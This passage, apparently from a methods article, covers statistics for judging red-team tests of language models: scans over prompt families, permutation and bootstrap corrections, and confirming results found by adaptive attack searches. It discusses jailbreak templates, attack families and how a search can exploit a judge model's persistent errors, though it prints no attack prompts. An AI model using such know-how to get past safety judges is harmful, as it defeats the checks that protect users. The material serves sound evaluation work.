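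The null distribution may also change along the range. High temperatures can produce incoherent text, which some judges mistake for compliance, so a scan that assumes a constant false-positive rate might find the temperature at which the judge is least reliable. The tester should calculate each local p-value from harmless responses generated at a similar temperature.

When a tester scans two settings at once, such as temperature and position in a conversation, the region where q exceeds c is a set of patches on a surface. Vitells and Gross extended the correction to this case by replacing the count of crossings with the Euler characteristic, which is the number of patches minus the number of holes in them. Grosso and colleagues report that as few as 20 simulations were enough to estimate the correction for a search of the sky for neutrino sources, and that 200,000 full simulations confirmed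 it.

Grosso and colleagues list uses of the crossing method and its variants in particle physics, astrophysics and cosmology. Their list does not include red teaming, but the review is about physics, so a published red-teaming study may still have used the method.

Raw prompt text is poorly suited to a scan over windows. Alphabetical order doesn't predict how a target model will respond, and changing one word can turn a refusal into an answer. Embeddings place similar prompts near each other, but they have hundreds of dimensions or more, and scores may not vary smoothly between neighbours. Categories of harm and styles of attack have no natural order either, so a search across them needs a scan over groups instead of windows.

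## Can a group of failures be significant when no single prompt is?

Suppose the tester in the running example again counts every score above 2.33 as a failure, which gives a 1% false-positive rate. About 100 of the 10,000 prompts should then seem to fail by chance, and exactly 100 do. But four of these failures come from a family of 20 paraphrases of one request. Each of the four scored about 2.5, and about 60 harmless responses would score higher than that, so none of them stands out. Together they look much more suspicious, because a family of 20 should produce an average of only 0.2 failures by chance.

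Epidemiologists face this problem when someone notices that a town has many cases of cancer. *Evaluating cluster alarms*, a study of brain cancer in Los Alamos, New Mexico, used a scan statistic to correct for people raising such alarms only after seeing the cases. With this correction, the excess in Los Alamos was not statistically significant.

### Kulldorff's scan

The statistician Martin Kulldorff published the standard method in 1997. It compares the rate of cases inside a group with the rate outside, repeats this for every group on a list, and keeps the highest result. Neill (2012), in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, gives the formula. Let T be the total number of failures, C the number in the group, and B the number expected there if failures were spread evenly over all prompts. When C is greater than B,

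score = C log(C/B) + (T − C) log((T − C)/(T − B))

and otherwise the score is 0. This log-likelihood ratio measures how much better two failure rates, one inside the group and one outside, explain the data than a single rate does. For the suspicious family, C is 4, B is 0.2 and T is 100, so the score is 11.98 − 3.73, or about 8.3.

The formula scores groups of different sizes on one scale. A topic with 12 failures in 400 prompts has three times as many failures as expected, but scores only 5.5.

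A score of 8.3 means that two rates fit the data nearly 4,000 times better than one, but the tester picked the highest-scoring of 500 families. To find how often chance alone would produce a score this high, the tester simulates data under the null hypothesis many times, calculates the highest score over all the groups each time, and counts how often it reaches 8.3. This works even if the groups overlap, because every simulation includes the same overlaps.

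All the families here have 20 prompts, so the family with the most failures has the highest score, and the tester can directly calculate the probability of that many failures by chance. If each prompt fails independently with probability 1%, the binomial distribution gives a family chosen in advance a 4.3 in 100,000 chance of four or more failures. Over 500 families, the union bound gives a global p-value of at most 2.1%. The family's result is therefore significant at the 5% level, although the worst single score in the test, 4.0, was not, with a global p-value of 27%.

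Kulldorff's scan compares each group with the rest of the test, so it cannot detect a problem that affects all groups equally. If the target failed on 3% of the prompts in every family, no family would stand out. Neill describes an alternative, the expectation-based scan, which compares each group with a baseline fixed beforehand. Its score is C log(C/B) + B − C, where C is the number of failures in the group and B is the number expected under the baseline. A red team that has measured its judge's false-positive rate can use that rate to set the baseline.

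### Paraphrases that fail together

The 0.021 relies on the binomial distribution, which assumes that the judge's errors on the 20 paraphrases are independent. If the judge misjudges some requests more often than others, harmless paraphrases of the same request will fail together. The union bound does not correct for this, because the 4.3 in 100,000 that it multiplies by 500 is already wrong.

A more realistic null hypothesis is that each family has its own false-positive rate, drawn from a Beta distribution with a mean of 1%. The more these rates vary, the more strongly two verdicts in the same family are correlated.

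| Correlation between verdicts in a family | Standard deviation of the families' rates | Chance that a given family has 4 or more failures | Chance that at least one of 500 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.004% | 2.1% |
| 0.002 | 0.4 points | 0.010% | 5.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.0 points | 0.062% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 2.2 points | 0.63% | 96% |

A correlation of 0.01 between verdicts, which corresponds to only about 0.1 between normal scores, is enough to make the family unremarkable. Ignoring the similarity between paraphrases makes a tester too cautious about the worst single score, but in a scan over families it leads the tester to report clusters that are not significant.

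It is also hard to show that the correlation is small enough. Suppose the tester has the judge score known harmless responses to all 10,000 prompts and measures how much the number of false alarms varies between families. A correlation of 0.002 increases the variance of these counts by 4%, but with 500 families the variance estimate has a sampling error of about 6%. The tester can't determine from one such run whether the global p-value is 2% or 5%, but could probably detect a correlation of 0.01, which increases the variance by 19%.

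Randomly shuffling the verdicts among all the prompts would not reveal the problem either, because shuffling breaks up the families and gives a global p-value of about 0.020 whatever the correlation. The next section covers when shuffling is valid.

### Scoring a subset of prompts

When the tester does not know in advance which prompts belong together, subset scanning can search for the most unusual subset of the data. It can use graded scores as well as pass/fail verdicts.

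First, the tester ranks each score among M reference scores from harmless responses. If r of them are at least as high, the empirical p-value is (r + 1)/(M + 1). Ties are a problem when a judge gives whole-number ratings. McFowland, Speakman and Neill (2013), in *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection*, point out that if every response gets the same rating, this formula gives every response a p-value of 1, even though the ratings contain no information. They instead give each tied score a range of p-values, from 0 to 1 in this case, and count the share of the range below a given cut-off.

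Next, the tester chooses a cut-off t. In a subset of n prompts, about nt of the p-values should be below t under the null hypothesis. If k of them are, there are two common ways to score the excess:

- higher criticism = (k − nt)/√(nt(1 − t))
- Berk–Jones = k log(k/(nt)) + (n − k) log((n − k)/(n − nt))

Higher criticism is the number of p-values below a cut-off, minus the number expected by chance, divided by the standard deviation of that count under chance. The statistician John Tukey proposed the idea, and David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed it in 2004. The Berk–Jones score, from 1979, is a log-likelihood ratio like Kulldorff's. For both, the tester tries many cut-offs and keeps the highest value, so either a few very low p-values or many slightly low ones can produce a high score.

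Higher criticism and Berk–Jones can give different rankings of which family is more unusual. With a cut-off of 0.01, the family with four failures scores 8.5 on higher criticism and 8.6 on Berk–Jones. With a cut-off of 0.0001, a family of 20 in which one prompt has a p-value of 0.0001 and the rest are ordinary scores 22.3 on higher criticism but only 5.2 on Berk–Jones. If the p-values are independent, a single p-value that low occurs by chance in about 1 in 500 families, and four failures in about 1 in 23,000. Only Berk–Jones therefore ranks the two families correctly.

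This happens because higher criticism treats small counts as if they were normally distributed. Li and Siegmund (2015), in *Higher Criticism*, worked out how much this matters when a tester applies either score to one fixed set of independent tests. For 1,000 tests, the higher criticism threshold rises from 10 at the 1% significance level to 31 at the 0.1% level. The Berk–Jones threshold rises only from 3.5 to 4.1, on a different scale that they obtained by doubling the score and taking the square root.

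In one comparison, about 20 of 1,000 tests had a real effect of 2.5 standard deviations. At the 1% level, higher criticism detected that real effects were present 68% of the time, and a slightly modified Berk–Jones score did so 90% of the time. When about five tests had a real effect of four standard deviations, the rates were 89% for higher criticism and 87% for the modified Berk–Jones score.

Such a test can also detect that a whole test set contains too many mild failures. Suppose 160 of the 10,000 prompts had scored above 2.33 instead of 100, and that the excess was greatest at this cut-off. If the scores are independent, the chance of at least 160 is about 2 in 100 million. On Li and Siegmund's scale, the Berk–Jones score is 5.5, far above the 1% threshold of about 3.6. The higher criticism score is 6.0, well below its threshold of 10. The Berk–Jones test shows that some responses are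 not harmless, but it doesn't identify them.

All these thresholds assume independent tests. As McFowland and colleagues note, the expected number of low p-values is nt even when the tests are dependent, but the standard deviation in the higher-criticism formula is correct only when the tests are independent. *The Generalized Higher Criticism for Testing SNP-Set Effects in Genetic Association Studies* (Barnett, Mukherjee and Lin, 2017) presents a version for sets of correlated genetic variants.

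### Searching 2^10,000 subsets by sorting

A set of 10,000 prompts has 2^10,000 subsets, or about 10^3,010. Neill proved that for many scores, including Kulldorff's, a tester can find the highest-scoring subset by checking only 10,000 of them. The tester ranks the prompts by a priority, which for Kulldorff's score is the number of failures divided by the number expected. The highest-scoring subset always consists of the first j prompts in this order, for some j. Neill calls this method linear-time subset scanning.

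The proof considers a subset that includes one record but leaves out another of higher priority. The score depends only on the subset's totals, C and B. Neill compares two changes, dropping the lower-priority record and adding the higher-priority one. The line segment between the two resulting pairs of totals contains a point with the same B as the original subset and at least as many failures. Since the score rises with C, it is at least as high at that point as for the original subset. The score is also convex, so it is highest at one end of the segment. At least one of the two changes therefore gives a score at least as high as the original, and the tester can repeat the argument until the subset includes no record of lower priority than one it leaves out.

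For one day of hospital data from 97 zip codes around Pittsburgh, sorting takes about 0.04 seconds, while Neill estimates that an exhaustive search would take more than 10^20 years.

When each prompt has one p-value, the best subset for a given cut-off t consists of every prompt below the cut-off, so k equals n and the Berk–Jones score becomes n log(1/t). The tester sorts the p-values, multiplies j by the logarithm of one over the j-th smallest for each j, and keeps the highest result.

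### A fast search does not supply a p-value

Sorting finds the highest-scoring subset but doesn't show whether its score is unusual. If all 10,000 responses are harmless and their scores are independent, the j-th smallest p-value is about j/10,000. The Berk–Jones score then peaks at about 3,700, when j is also about 3,700. Every harmless test set of this size produces a score close to that, so the tester can't read it as an ordinary log-likelihood ratio, which would make it overwhelming evidence of failure. To find the chance level, the tester has to run the same search on many null datasets and compare the highest scores.

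These scores vary by about 50 from one harmless test set to the next. A family of 20 prompts, each with a p-value of 1 in 100,000, would raise the highest score by only about 13. An unrestricted subset scan would therefore miss a family that Kulldorff's scan would find easily. The tester can avoid this by capping the cut-off at 0.001, for example. The highest score would then be about 70 for harmless data and about 200 with the family included. McFowland and colleagues recommend a lower cap when the tester expects individual anomalies to be more extreme. The tester should choose the cap before seeing the scores.

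Neill found a similar weakness in the hospital data. He added 2,000 simulated disease outbreaks to real records of emergency visits and set each method's alarm threshold from its highest scores on the days without an added outbreak. With one false alarm a month, a scan over circles on the map detected 79% of the outbreaks and took 9.4 days on average, while the scan over all subsets detected 71% and took 10.3 days. The most successful scans searched only among nearby locations. One that looked for the best subset among each location and its nine nearest neighbours took 7.6 days. The best version of each such method detected over 90% of the outbreaks.

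Neill chose the neighbourhood of ten locations because it did best on these same outbreaks, so the exact figure is probably somewhat optimistic. But every neighbourhood size he tried from 5 to 45 detected outbreaks sooner than the circles did.

### Scans inside neural networks

Researchers have also applied subset scanning to activations, the numbers that a neural network's units compute while processing an input. They compare each unit's activation with its activations on normal inputs to get one p-value per unit, then search for the most unusual subset of units.

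In an early example, Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, looked for recordings that an attacker had altered slightly to make a speech-recognition system transcribe the wrong words. For the DeepSpeech system, they used 800 clean recordings as the reference and tested 200 clean and 90 altered ones. They scored each recording by its highest Berk–Jones score and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), here the chance that an altered recording scores higher than a clean one.

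The headline AUC of 0.98 comes from the best of four layers. The other three had AUCs of 0.57, 0.53 and 0.04, and an AUC of 0.04 means that clean recordings almost always scored higher. Luck can't explain 0.98 with this many recordings, and the same layer also did best on a second dataset, with 0.97. But on another speech system, the best layer reached only 0.76. A defender would need to know before the attack which layer to use.

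Cintas, Das and colleagues (2022) compared scanning groups with scanning single items in *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning*. They modified an image generator by switching on normally quiet units, and asked people which of the resulting images seemed creative. For images of handwritten digits, scanning the activations for one image at a time gave an AUC of 0.53, little better than guessing. Scanning groups of images gave an AUC of 0.97 for telling groups that were 10% creative from entirely normal groups.

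Comparing with normal groups gives the right kind of null distribution, because it repeats the search on data without the anomaly. However, Cintas and colleagues drew the groups from the same few hundred images, so they were not independent. The modification also changed unit activity, which is exactly what the scan measures.

Rateike, Cintas and colleagues applied the method to two language models, BERT and the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT, in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023). They used "hallucination" to mean a factual error, and gave the models true and false statements about cities, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya." Each test set had 800 sentences, 10% of them false. The scan alternated between finding the best subset of sentences for a fixed set of units and the best subset of units for those sentences. Each step is exact, but the procedure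 can stop at a subset that is not the best overall.

For OPT, one version of the scan found 61% of the false sentences at layer 20, and 45% of the sentences it selected were false. A classifier trained on labelled true and false statements found 74% of them, but only 33% of its selections were false. At layer 24, 69% of the scan's selections were false on average, although this varied widely between test sets. For BERT, between 7% and 11% of the scan's selections were false, about what random selection would give.

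These percentages measure how well the selected sentences match the labels, which a tester looking for unknown failures would not have. The scan returns a subset even when every sentence is true, so a tester would have to repeat it on many sets of true sentences to get a p-value for the subset's score.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) scores each input individually for anomalies, and several of its methods had an average AUC of about 0.9 across layers on a subtraction task. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) compared 100 normal queries with 100 attacks and found that the attacks activated far more units in certain layers. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) is closer to a group scan. It fits a small number of localized functions to the regions where new data differ most from reference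 data. In a language experiment, it isolated a group of unusual lines of text. In an image experiment, the most unusual points included false positives and belonged to several classes, so a group that stands out statistically may not correspond to a recognizable kind of failure.

### What would a scan of red-team prompts need?

To scan over attack families or topics, the tester again has to define the groups before scoring, but a prompt can belong to several groups, such as those based on its request, template and topic. If the groups differ greatly in size, the tester can use the size-dependent thresholds from the previous section.

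As with windows, each group needs its own baseline, which the tester can estimate from harmless responses or a reference model. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless chemistry responses, four or more failures in a chemistry group of 20 are about 60 times as likely as they would be at the overall rate of 1%.

The null data must preserve the tendency of related prompts to fail together. The most direct method is to repeat the whole test with harmless responses, but 200 repetitions would require two million judgements. Fitting a model of the variation between families, such as the Beta distribution above, takes much less work, but small errors in the model can determine whether the result is significant. When the tester does not know the distribution of the scores, *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies* (2015) suggests replacing them with their ranks, although ranking does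 not correct for dependence within families.

For prompts without predefined groups, the tester could adapt Neill's local search to embeddings by searching each prompt and its nearest neighbours for the best subset. In the running example, a prompt's 19 nearest neighbours would often be the other paraphrases of its request, so the same dependence would arise. If verdicts are yes-or-no and all the prompts have the same baseline, the best subset of any neighbourhood contains only the prompts that failed. Its failure rate is therefore always 100%, which doesn't measure how often the target fails on similar prompts.

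*Evaluating cluster alarms* recommends using the scan to decide which alarms to investigate. For the suspicious family, the tester can write 50 new paraphrases of the request. If the judge's true flag rate for that request is 20%, it will flag about ten of the responses, compared with an average of 0.5 at the usual rate of 1%. Like resending the worst prompt, this needs no correction for the search, but the judge would repeat any misreading specific to the request. Someone who can recognize harmful content should therefore read the flagged responses, starting with the original four.

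## Can the chance distribution of the maximum be simulated?

The accuracy of the corrections for similar prompts, windows and groups depends on how well the tester describes the dependence between scores. A simulation that takes this dependence from real scores doesn't need the description, but it does need data in which the failure is absent. A reference model can help. The tester assumes that the target behaves exactly like the reference model, then swaps their scores at random to see how large a difference chance would produce. This works when the prompts are fixed before testing, but an adaptive search needs a different simulation.

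### Swapping the two models' labels

Ronald Fisher, a pioneer of permutation tests, tested the difference between two averages by shuffling the observations and counting how often the shuffled difference exceeded the real one (*Permutation inference for the general linear model*). Peter Westfall and Stanley Young later extended the idea to many correlated tests at once.

Suppose the 20 paraphrases in each family of the running example come from the same 20 templates, and the tester also sends all 10,000 prompts to a reference model. To find out whether any template works better on the target, the tester takes these steps:

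1. For each template, average the target's score minus the reference model's score over the 500 families, and divide by the standard error. Keep the largest of the 20 results.
2. Toss a coin for each family. On heads, swap the labels "target" and "reference" on all 20 of its pairs of scores.
3. Recalculate the 20 results and keep the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and count how many of these simulated maxima are at least as large as the real one. Call this number b.

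Then

global p-value = (1 + b)/(1 + B)

If each score has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge's errors are independent, each template's average difference has a standard error of 0.063. Suppose the largest average difference is 0.18, or 2.85 standard errors, and 29 of 999 simulated maxima reach it. The global p-value is then 0.030, compared with 0.044 from the union bound over 20 templates.

A swap changes only the sign of a difference, so the standard error should be computed from the root mean square of the 500 differences, which doesn't depend on their signs.

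### Why the correlation survives

Each swap applies to all 20 of a family's score pairs at once. If two templates tend to produce similar differences on the same request, they still do after the swap, so their averages also rise and fall together in the simulation. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains that brain imaging researchers permute complete images for the same reason.

For a global p-value of 5%, the threshold for 20 templates would be about 1.64 standard errors if they were all exact copies, about 2.65 if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, and 2.80 if they were unrelated. The simulation finds the right threshold without estimating any correlations. According to *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011), under certain conditions the procedure does as well as one that uses the true distribution when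 the number of tests is very large.

When tasks within a family share structure, the test has to swap model labels for whole families rather than for individual tasks. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) did this when comparing seven models on 136 software-deployment tasks in 14 families. Each family's labels are either swapped or left alone, which gives 16,384 combinations, few enough for a computer to list them all. The top model's lead over a smaller sibling had a p-value of 0.0015, and its lead over the runner-up had a p-value of 0.59. Each test concerns the average difference between one pair of models, so it does not correct for the choice among 21 possible pairs. The union bound corrects for that choice by multiplying the p-value by 21, which raises 0.0015 to about 0.03.

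A small global p-value shows that the models differ on some template. To say which one, the tester needs a condition that *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) calls subset pivotality. Here, this means the largest result among templates where the models don't differ has the same distribution whether or not they differ on other templates.

### Why the p-value cannot be zero

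Under the null hypothesis, the real maximum is another draw from the same distribution as the B simulated maxima. It is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values, and the chance that at most b simulated maxima reach it is (b + 1)/(B + 1). With B = 999, the p-value cannot be below 0.001.

Many analysts report b/B instead. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this usually produces too many false positives. With 20 simulations and a cut-off of 5%, the false-positive rate is 9.5%. The error is worse with many tests. In the paper's example, an analyst runs 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, and about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero by chance. No correction for multiple comparisons can remove them, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

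Extra swaps reuse the same scores and need no more model calls, so the tester can easily choose a larger B. But the number of families also limits how small the p-value can be. With ten families there are only 1,024 ways to assign the labels, so even listing all of them cannot give a p-value below about 0.001.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact. If the tester draws swaps at random and some repeat, the p-value is slightly too high, which is safer than too low.

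### What exchangeability requires

*Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* defines observations as exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Here, swapping the two models' scores within any family must leave the joint distribution of all the scores unchanged. The templates need not be exchangeable with each other, and some requests can be much more dangerous than others.

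The null hypothesis is therefore stricter than "the target is no worse on average". *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about shuffling responses to two versions of a prompt. The p-value is valid if the two response distributions are identical, and the test detects only differences that affect the chosen similarity scores.

Exchangeability can fail even when the target is no more dangerous than the reference model. A judge may misread one model's style of refusal more often, or the tester may reuse old scores from a different version of the judge. The tester may also have written the prompts by looking for weaknesses in the target, which will make it look worse than an equally safe reference model.

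### A maximum test for compressed models

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a version of this test to check whether compressing a language model makes it less accurate. They give the original and compressed models the same questions from several benchmarks and consider only the questions that exactly one model answers correctly. If the models are equally accurate, each should be right on about half of these. Their "max drop" test finds the benchmark with the largest standardized drop in accuracy and uses simulated coin tosses to estimate how often chance alone would produce a largest drop at least as big. For graded scores, they instead randomly flip the signs of the differences between the two models' scores.

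In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, the max drop test was the most powerful when only one benchmark got worse, but pooling all the questions worked better when every benchmark got slightly worse.

For one version of Llama 3.1 with 8-bit weights, 17 of the 21 disagreements on GPQA, one of six benchmarks, went against the compressed model. The max drop p-value was 0.014, while the pooled p-value was 0.21. But Kübler and colleagues tested 17 model variants, so a single p-value of 0.014 could easily be due to chance.

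They also compared one model with itself under the same settings, with different software, with fewer processors and on different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but all four max drop p-values were above 0.7. A red team could compare the reference model with itself in the same way, but would need many such runs to measure the false-positive rate.

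Their results include three max drop p-values of exactly zero because the version for right-or-wrong scores uses the plain proportion b/B. This hardly matters here, since all three models had clearly become less accurate. The version for graded scores uses the correct formula.

Kübler and colleagues warn against counting repeated runs as new questions. If the original model wins six of ten disagreements, the p-value is 0.38. If the tester repeats a deterministic test 100 times, the original wins 600 of 1,000 and the p-value falls below one in a billion, although the tester has learned nothing new. Averaging the repeats for each prompt before comparing the models avoids this error.

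### Why swapping cannot test a single score

The swap test cannot determine whether the worst score of 4.0 is due to chance. Suppose the reference model scores 0 on the same prompt, and this difference of 4 is the largest in the test. In about half of the simulations, the prompt's family keeps its original labels, so the difference of 4 appears again. The global p-value is therefore at least about 0.5, and it would still be if the difference were 400. The template averages don't have this problem, because each of the 20 combines 500 families whose labels the tester swaps separately.

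To test individual prompts, the tester needs repeated responses. With ten responses from each model to one prompt, there are 184,756 ways to split the 20 scores into two groups of ten. If the tester compares ranks and shuffles each prompt's scores separately, the chance that the target gets the ten highest scores on at least one of 10,000 prompts is 5.3%, so even a perfect separation on one prompt would just miss the 5% level. With 11 responses from each model, the chance is 1.4%, but the test takes 220,000 model calls.

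Alternatively, the tester can send the whole list to the reference model 19 times and record the worst score each time. If the target behaves like the reference model, its worst score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 worst scores. The target's result is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds all 19 reference scores. If the judge's errors were independent and both models were harmless, about five of the 19 runs would reach 4.0, giving a global p-value of about 0.3.

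### The multiplier bootstrap

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2012), in *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums*, developed a method that can also work without a reference model. A red team could arrange its scores in a table with n goals as rows and p attack templates as columns. Let x_ij be the score for goal i under template j, minus the average that the null hypothesis allows. The statistic is

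T = largest over j of (1/√n) × Σ x_ij, summed over i from 1 to n

To simulate its chance distribution, the tester subtracts each column's average m_j, so that a real weakness does not inflate the simulated maxima. The tester then draws a standard normal number e_i for each row, multiplies the entire row by it, and calculates

W = largest over j of (1/√n) × Σ (x_ij − m_j) e_i

Repeating this with new multipliers gives many values of W to compare with T. Because all the scores in a row share a multiplier, the simulated column totals have the same correlations as the columns of the table. Label swapping works similarly, with multipliers of 1 and −1.

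Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the simulation works even when the table has many more columns than rows and the columns are correlated in any way, as long as the rows are independent. For bounded scores, the error in the simulated distribution vanishes as the table grows, provided that (log p)⁷/n shrinks towards zero fast enough, where p is the number of columns and n is the number of rows.

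The seventh power makes this condition hard to meet in tests of ordinary size. With 500 goals, the ratio is 4.3 for 20 templates and over 11,000 for 10,000 templates. The method may still work well at these sizes, and the normal approximation behind it was particularly accurate for high maxima in one of the paper's examples with heavy-tailed noise. But the theorem does not show how large the error is.

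### Rare failures and few repeats

Both methods have trouble with rare yes-or-no failures. With the false-positive rate of 1% used earlier, each template averages five false flags over 500 goals. For 20 independent templates, the normal approximation gives a 5% threshold of 12 flags, but at least one template reaches 12 in about 10% of harmless tests. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the threshold is three flags, and at least one template reaches it in 25% of harmless tests.

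These figures assume that the tester knows each column's variance. If the tester has to estimate it from the verdicts, a template with no flags has an estimated variance of zero, so its simulated total is always zero, as if the template could never fail. The theorem requires every column's variance to stay above some positive number, and Chernozhukov and colleagues note that this condition cannot be removed in general.

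Label swapping can remain valid when failures are rare, but it has little power. If a template makes the target fail on four goals and the reference model on none, random swapping would put all four failures on the target's side one time in 16. The p-value is therefore at least 0.06, even if the tester tried no other template. Extra repeats can make the estimate of each goal's failure rate more accurate, but they do not add rows to the table.

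### White's reality check

Finance has long had a version of this problem, because a trader can test thousands of strategies on one price history. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) tests the null hypothesis that the best strategy in a search is no better than a benchmark. The analyst records each strategy's average advantage over the benchmark and keeps the largest. To simulate chance, the analyst resamples the days in blocks of random length, because neighbouring days may be related. The analyst then recalculates each strategy's average, subtracts its original average, and again keeps the largest result.

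White tried 3,654 models for forecasting daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, one for every choice of three indicators from a list of 29. Over 758 days, the best model predicted the market's direction correctly 54.7% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the benchmark. Its p-value was 0.0036 when he treated it as the only model tried, but 0.20 when he accounted for having picked it from 3,654.

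Those two p-values correspond to only about 63 independent tests, probably because the models shared indicators and made similar forecasts. The figure of 63 is rough because White used 500 resamples, so a p-value of 0.0036 depends on only about two of them.

In a red-team version, attack methods replace the trading strategies and goals replace the days. The test would show whether the best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier comparison beats a benchmark of plain repeated sampling by more than chance explains. If some goals are related, the tester should resample whole families of goals.

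A team can also add attacks later without keeping all the old scores, because White's method needs only the current maximum, the simulated maxima and the random choices used for resampling. In his examples, the p-value fell when a new best model appeared and otherwise rose slowly.

The simulation should include the attacks that the team discarded, because they were part of the search. *Data snooping, technical trading, rule performance, and the bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1998) applies this principle by expanding an earlier study's 26 trading rules to the full set of rules from which they were drawn. However, including hopeless attacks can make a good one harder to detect, because the simulation assumes that every attack performs as well as the benchmark.

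### Choosing a simulation

The table compares the methods for the running example, with 20 templates and 500 requests. The call counts assume one response per prompt in each run.

| Method | Null hypothesis | Main assumptions | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label swapping | Target and reference model have the same score distribution | Labels are exchangeable within each family | 20,000 |
| Rerunning the reference model 19 times | Same as for label swapping | Runs are independent, under the same conditions | 200,000 |
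| Multiplier bootstrap | No template's average exceeds a stated level | Many independent families; failures not too rare | 10,000, or 20,000 with a reference model |
| Reality check | No template beats the unmodified request on average | Many families, resampled whole | 10,500 |

Kübler and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of testing by removing questions on which the two models are unlikely to differ. They asked the original model each question in one benchmark ten times with some randomness, and it was either always right or always wrong on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. The remaining questions included more than 85% of those on which two compressed models differed from the original. This shortcut is risky for a red team because it would remove prompts that the reference model always refuses, where a new failure would matter most.

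### Differences from a reference model

A significant difference does not show that the target is dangerous. With 20,282 questions, Kübler and colleagues detected an accuracy loss of only 0.3 percentage points, and they note that a model with some loss can still be useful. In the template example, the 0.18-point difference could mean that the target gives more helpful instructions for causing harm, or only that its refusals are longer and confuse the judge.

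A test against a reference model also cannot detect a flaw that both models share. If both give working instructions for the same 30% of harmful requests, the differences are close to zero and the p-value is not small. This could easily happen when the reference model is the target's predecessor, since the two may share much of their training. Testing against the judge's measured false-positive rate instead would reveal the flaw, as long as the judge recognizes those responses as harmful.

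## How can a result be tested when the prompts were found by an adaptive search?

In the running example, the tester wrote all 10,000 prompts before seeing any response, but many red teams use an adaptive search. In *CART* (2026), an automated red-teaming system, one model writes the probes and another judges the results. The judge's feedback guides later probes, and an early success can lead the system to try more strategies like it.

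### Why counting the prompts is not enough

Counting works in one case, when the judge's errors are independent from one response to the next, so that each harmless response has the same chance p of scoring 4.0 or higher whatever happened before. The chance of seeing such a score in N harmless responses is then at most Np, even if the tester studies all the earlier responses before choosing each prompt, because they don't help predict the next error.

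Correcting for the number of prompts tried fails when the judge's errors persist across prompts, because a search can use earlier scores to find them. Suppose a prompt has 20 slots with five possible wordings each, and each wording shifts the judge's score by a fixed amount unrelated to harm. The shifts are independent normal numbers, scaled so that the score of any prompt chosen in advance is standard normal. The tester starts with one prompt, tries the four other wordings in the first slot, keeps the highest-scoring of the five, and then does the same for each remaining slot. After 81 prompts, the final score averages 5.2 and reaches 4.0 about 96% of the time, although every response is harmless. For 81 prompts fixed in advance, the union bound puts the chance of any score reaching 4.0 at no more than 0.26%.

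The search does so well because it finds the highest score among all 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible prompts. A valid correction has to cover every prompt the search might have reached, but a real search doesn't come with a list of those prompts. If the third response had been different, the tester might have sent a different fourth prompt. Even if the judge gives only pass/fail verdicts, 81 responses allow 2⁸¹, or about 2 × 10²⁴, sequences of verdicts, each of which could lead to different prompts. A human tester could not say what they would have tried after each sequence.

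Physicists have the same problem when a machine-learning model decides where to look for a new particle. Grosso and colleagues treat it as a case of post-selection inference, which means testing a hypothesis on the same data used to choose it. In a classical search the choice is a single number, such as a mass, but in a machine-learning search it is spread over the model's weights. They describe three general solutions: testing on separate data, restricting what can be selected, and including the selection in the null distribution. A red team can use a similar version of each solution.

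### Fresh confirmation

The simplest remedy is to freeze the prompt and sample new responses to it, as with the worst prompt of a fixed test. The ordinary local p-value then applies, however long the search was, provided that the calculation excludes the responses that led the tester to the prompt.

Those responses are biased by the winner's curse. A search selects a prompt partly because it works and partly because its score happened to be high, and only the prompt's real effect carries over to new responses. If all 10,000 responses in the running example are harmless and the errors are new each time, the worst score averages about 3.85, but a second response to the selected prompt averages 0. Suppose instead that the prompts' true average scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. A prompt that scored 4.0 then has an expected true average of only 0.8.

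The same effect appears in one of Grosso and colleagues' simulations, where they planted signals in three of six channels. The strongest result was 6.2 standard deviations, in a channel where the planted signal should have produced 4.5 on average, so a report that mentioned only that channel would have exaggerated its signal. A weaker signal, which should have produced 3.5, came out at 2.35, and none of the corrections they tried detected it.

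A few repeated samples are often enough. Suppose the judge independently flags 1% of harmless responses to the frozen prompt, and the tester decides in advance to sample ten responses. Two flags give a p-value of 0.004. If the judge actually flags 30% of responses to this prompt, the test detects the problem 85% of the time, whether the search tried 100 prompts or a million. Rarer failures need more samples. If the true rate is 5%, a test with ten responses detects it only 9% of the time. With 100 responses, the tester needs four flags and gets them 74% of the time.

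A tester who runs confirmation tests on several prompts has to correct for the number of prompts tested. To claim that a general attack template found by the search works on new requests, the tester also has to confirm it on new requests, not just on new responses to the old ones. The tester could search on half of the requests and test on the other half. Alternatively, the tester could divide the requests into five parts and, for each part, test a template found using the other four. This tests every request, but the five searches share most of their requests. Grosso and colleagues report that p-values from the corresponding method in physics remain slightly biased.

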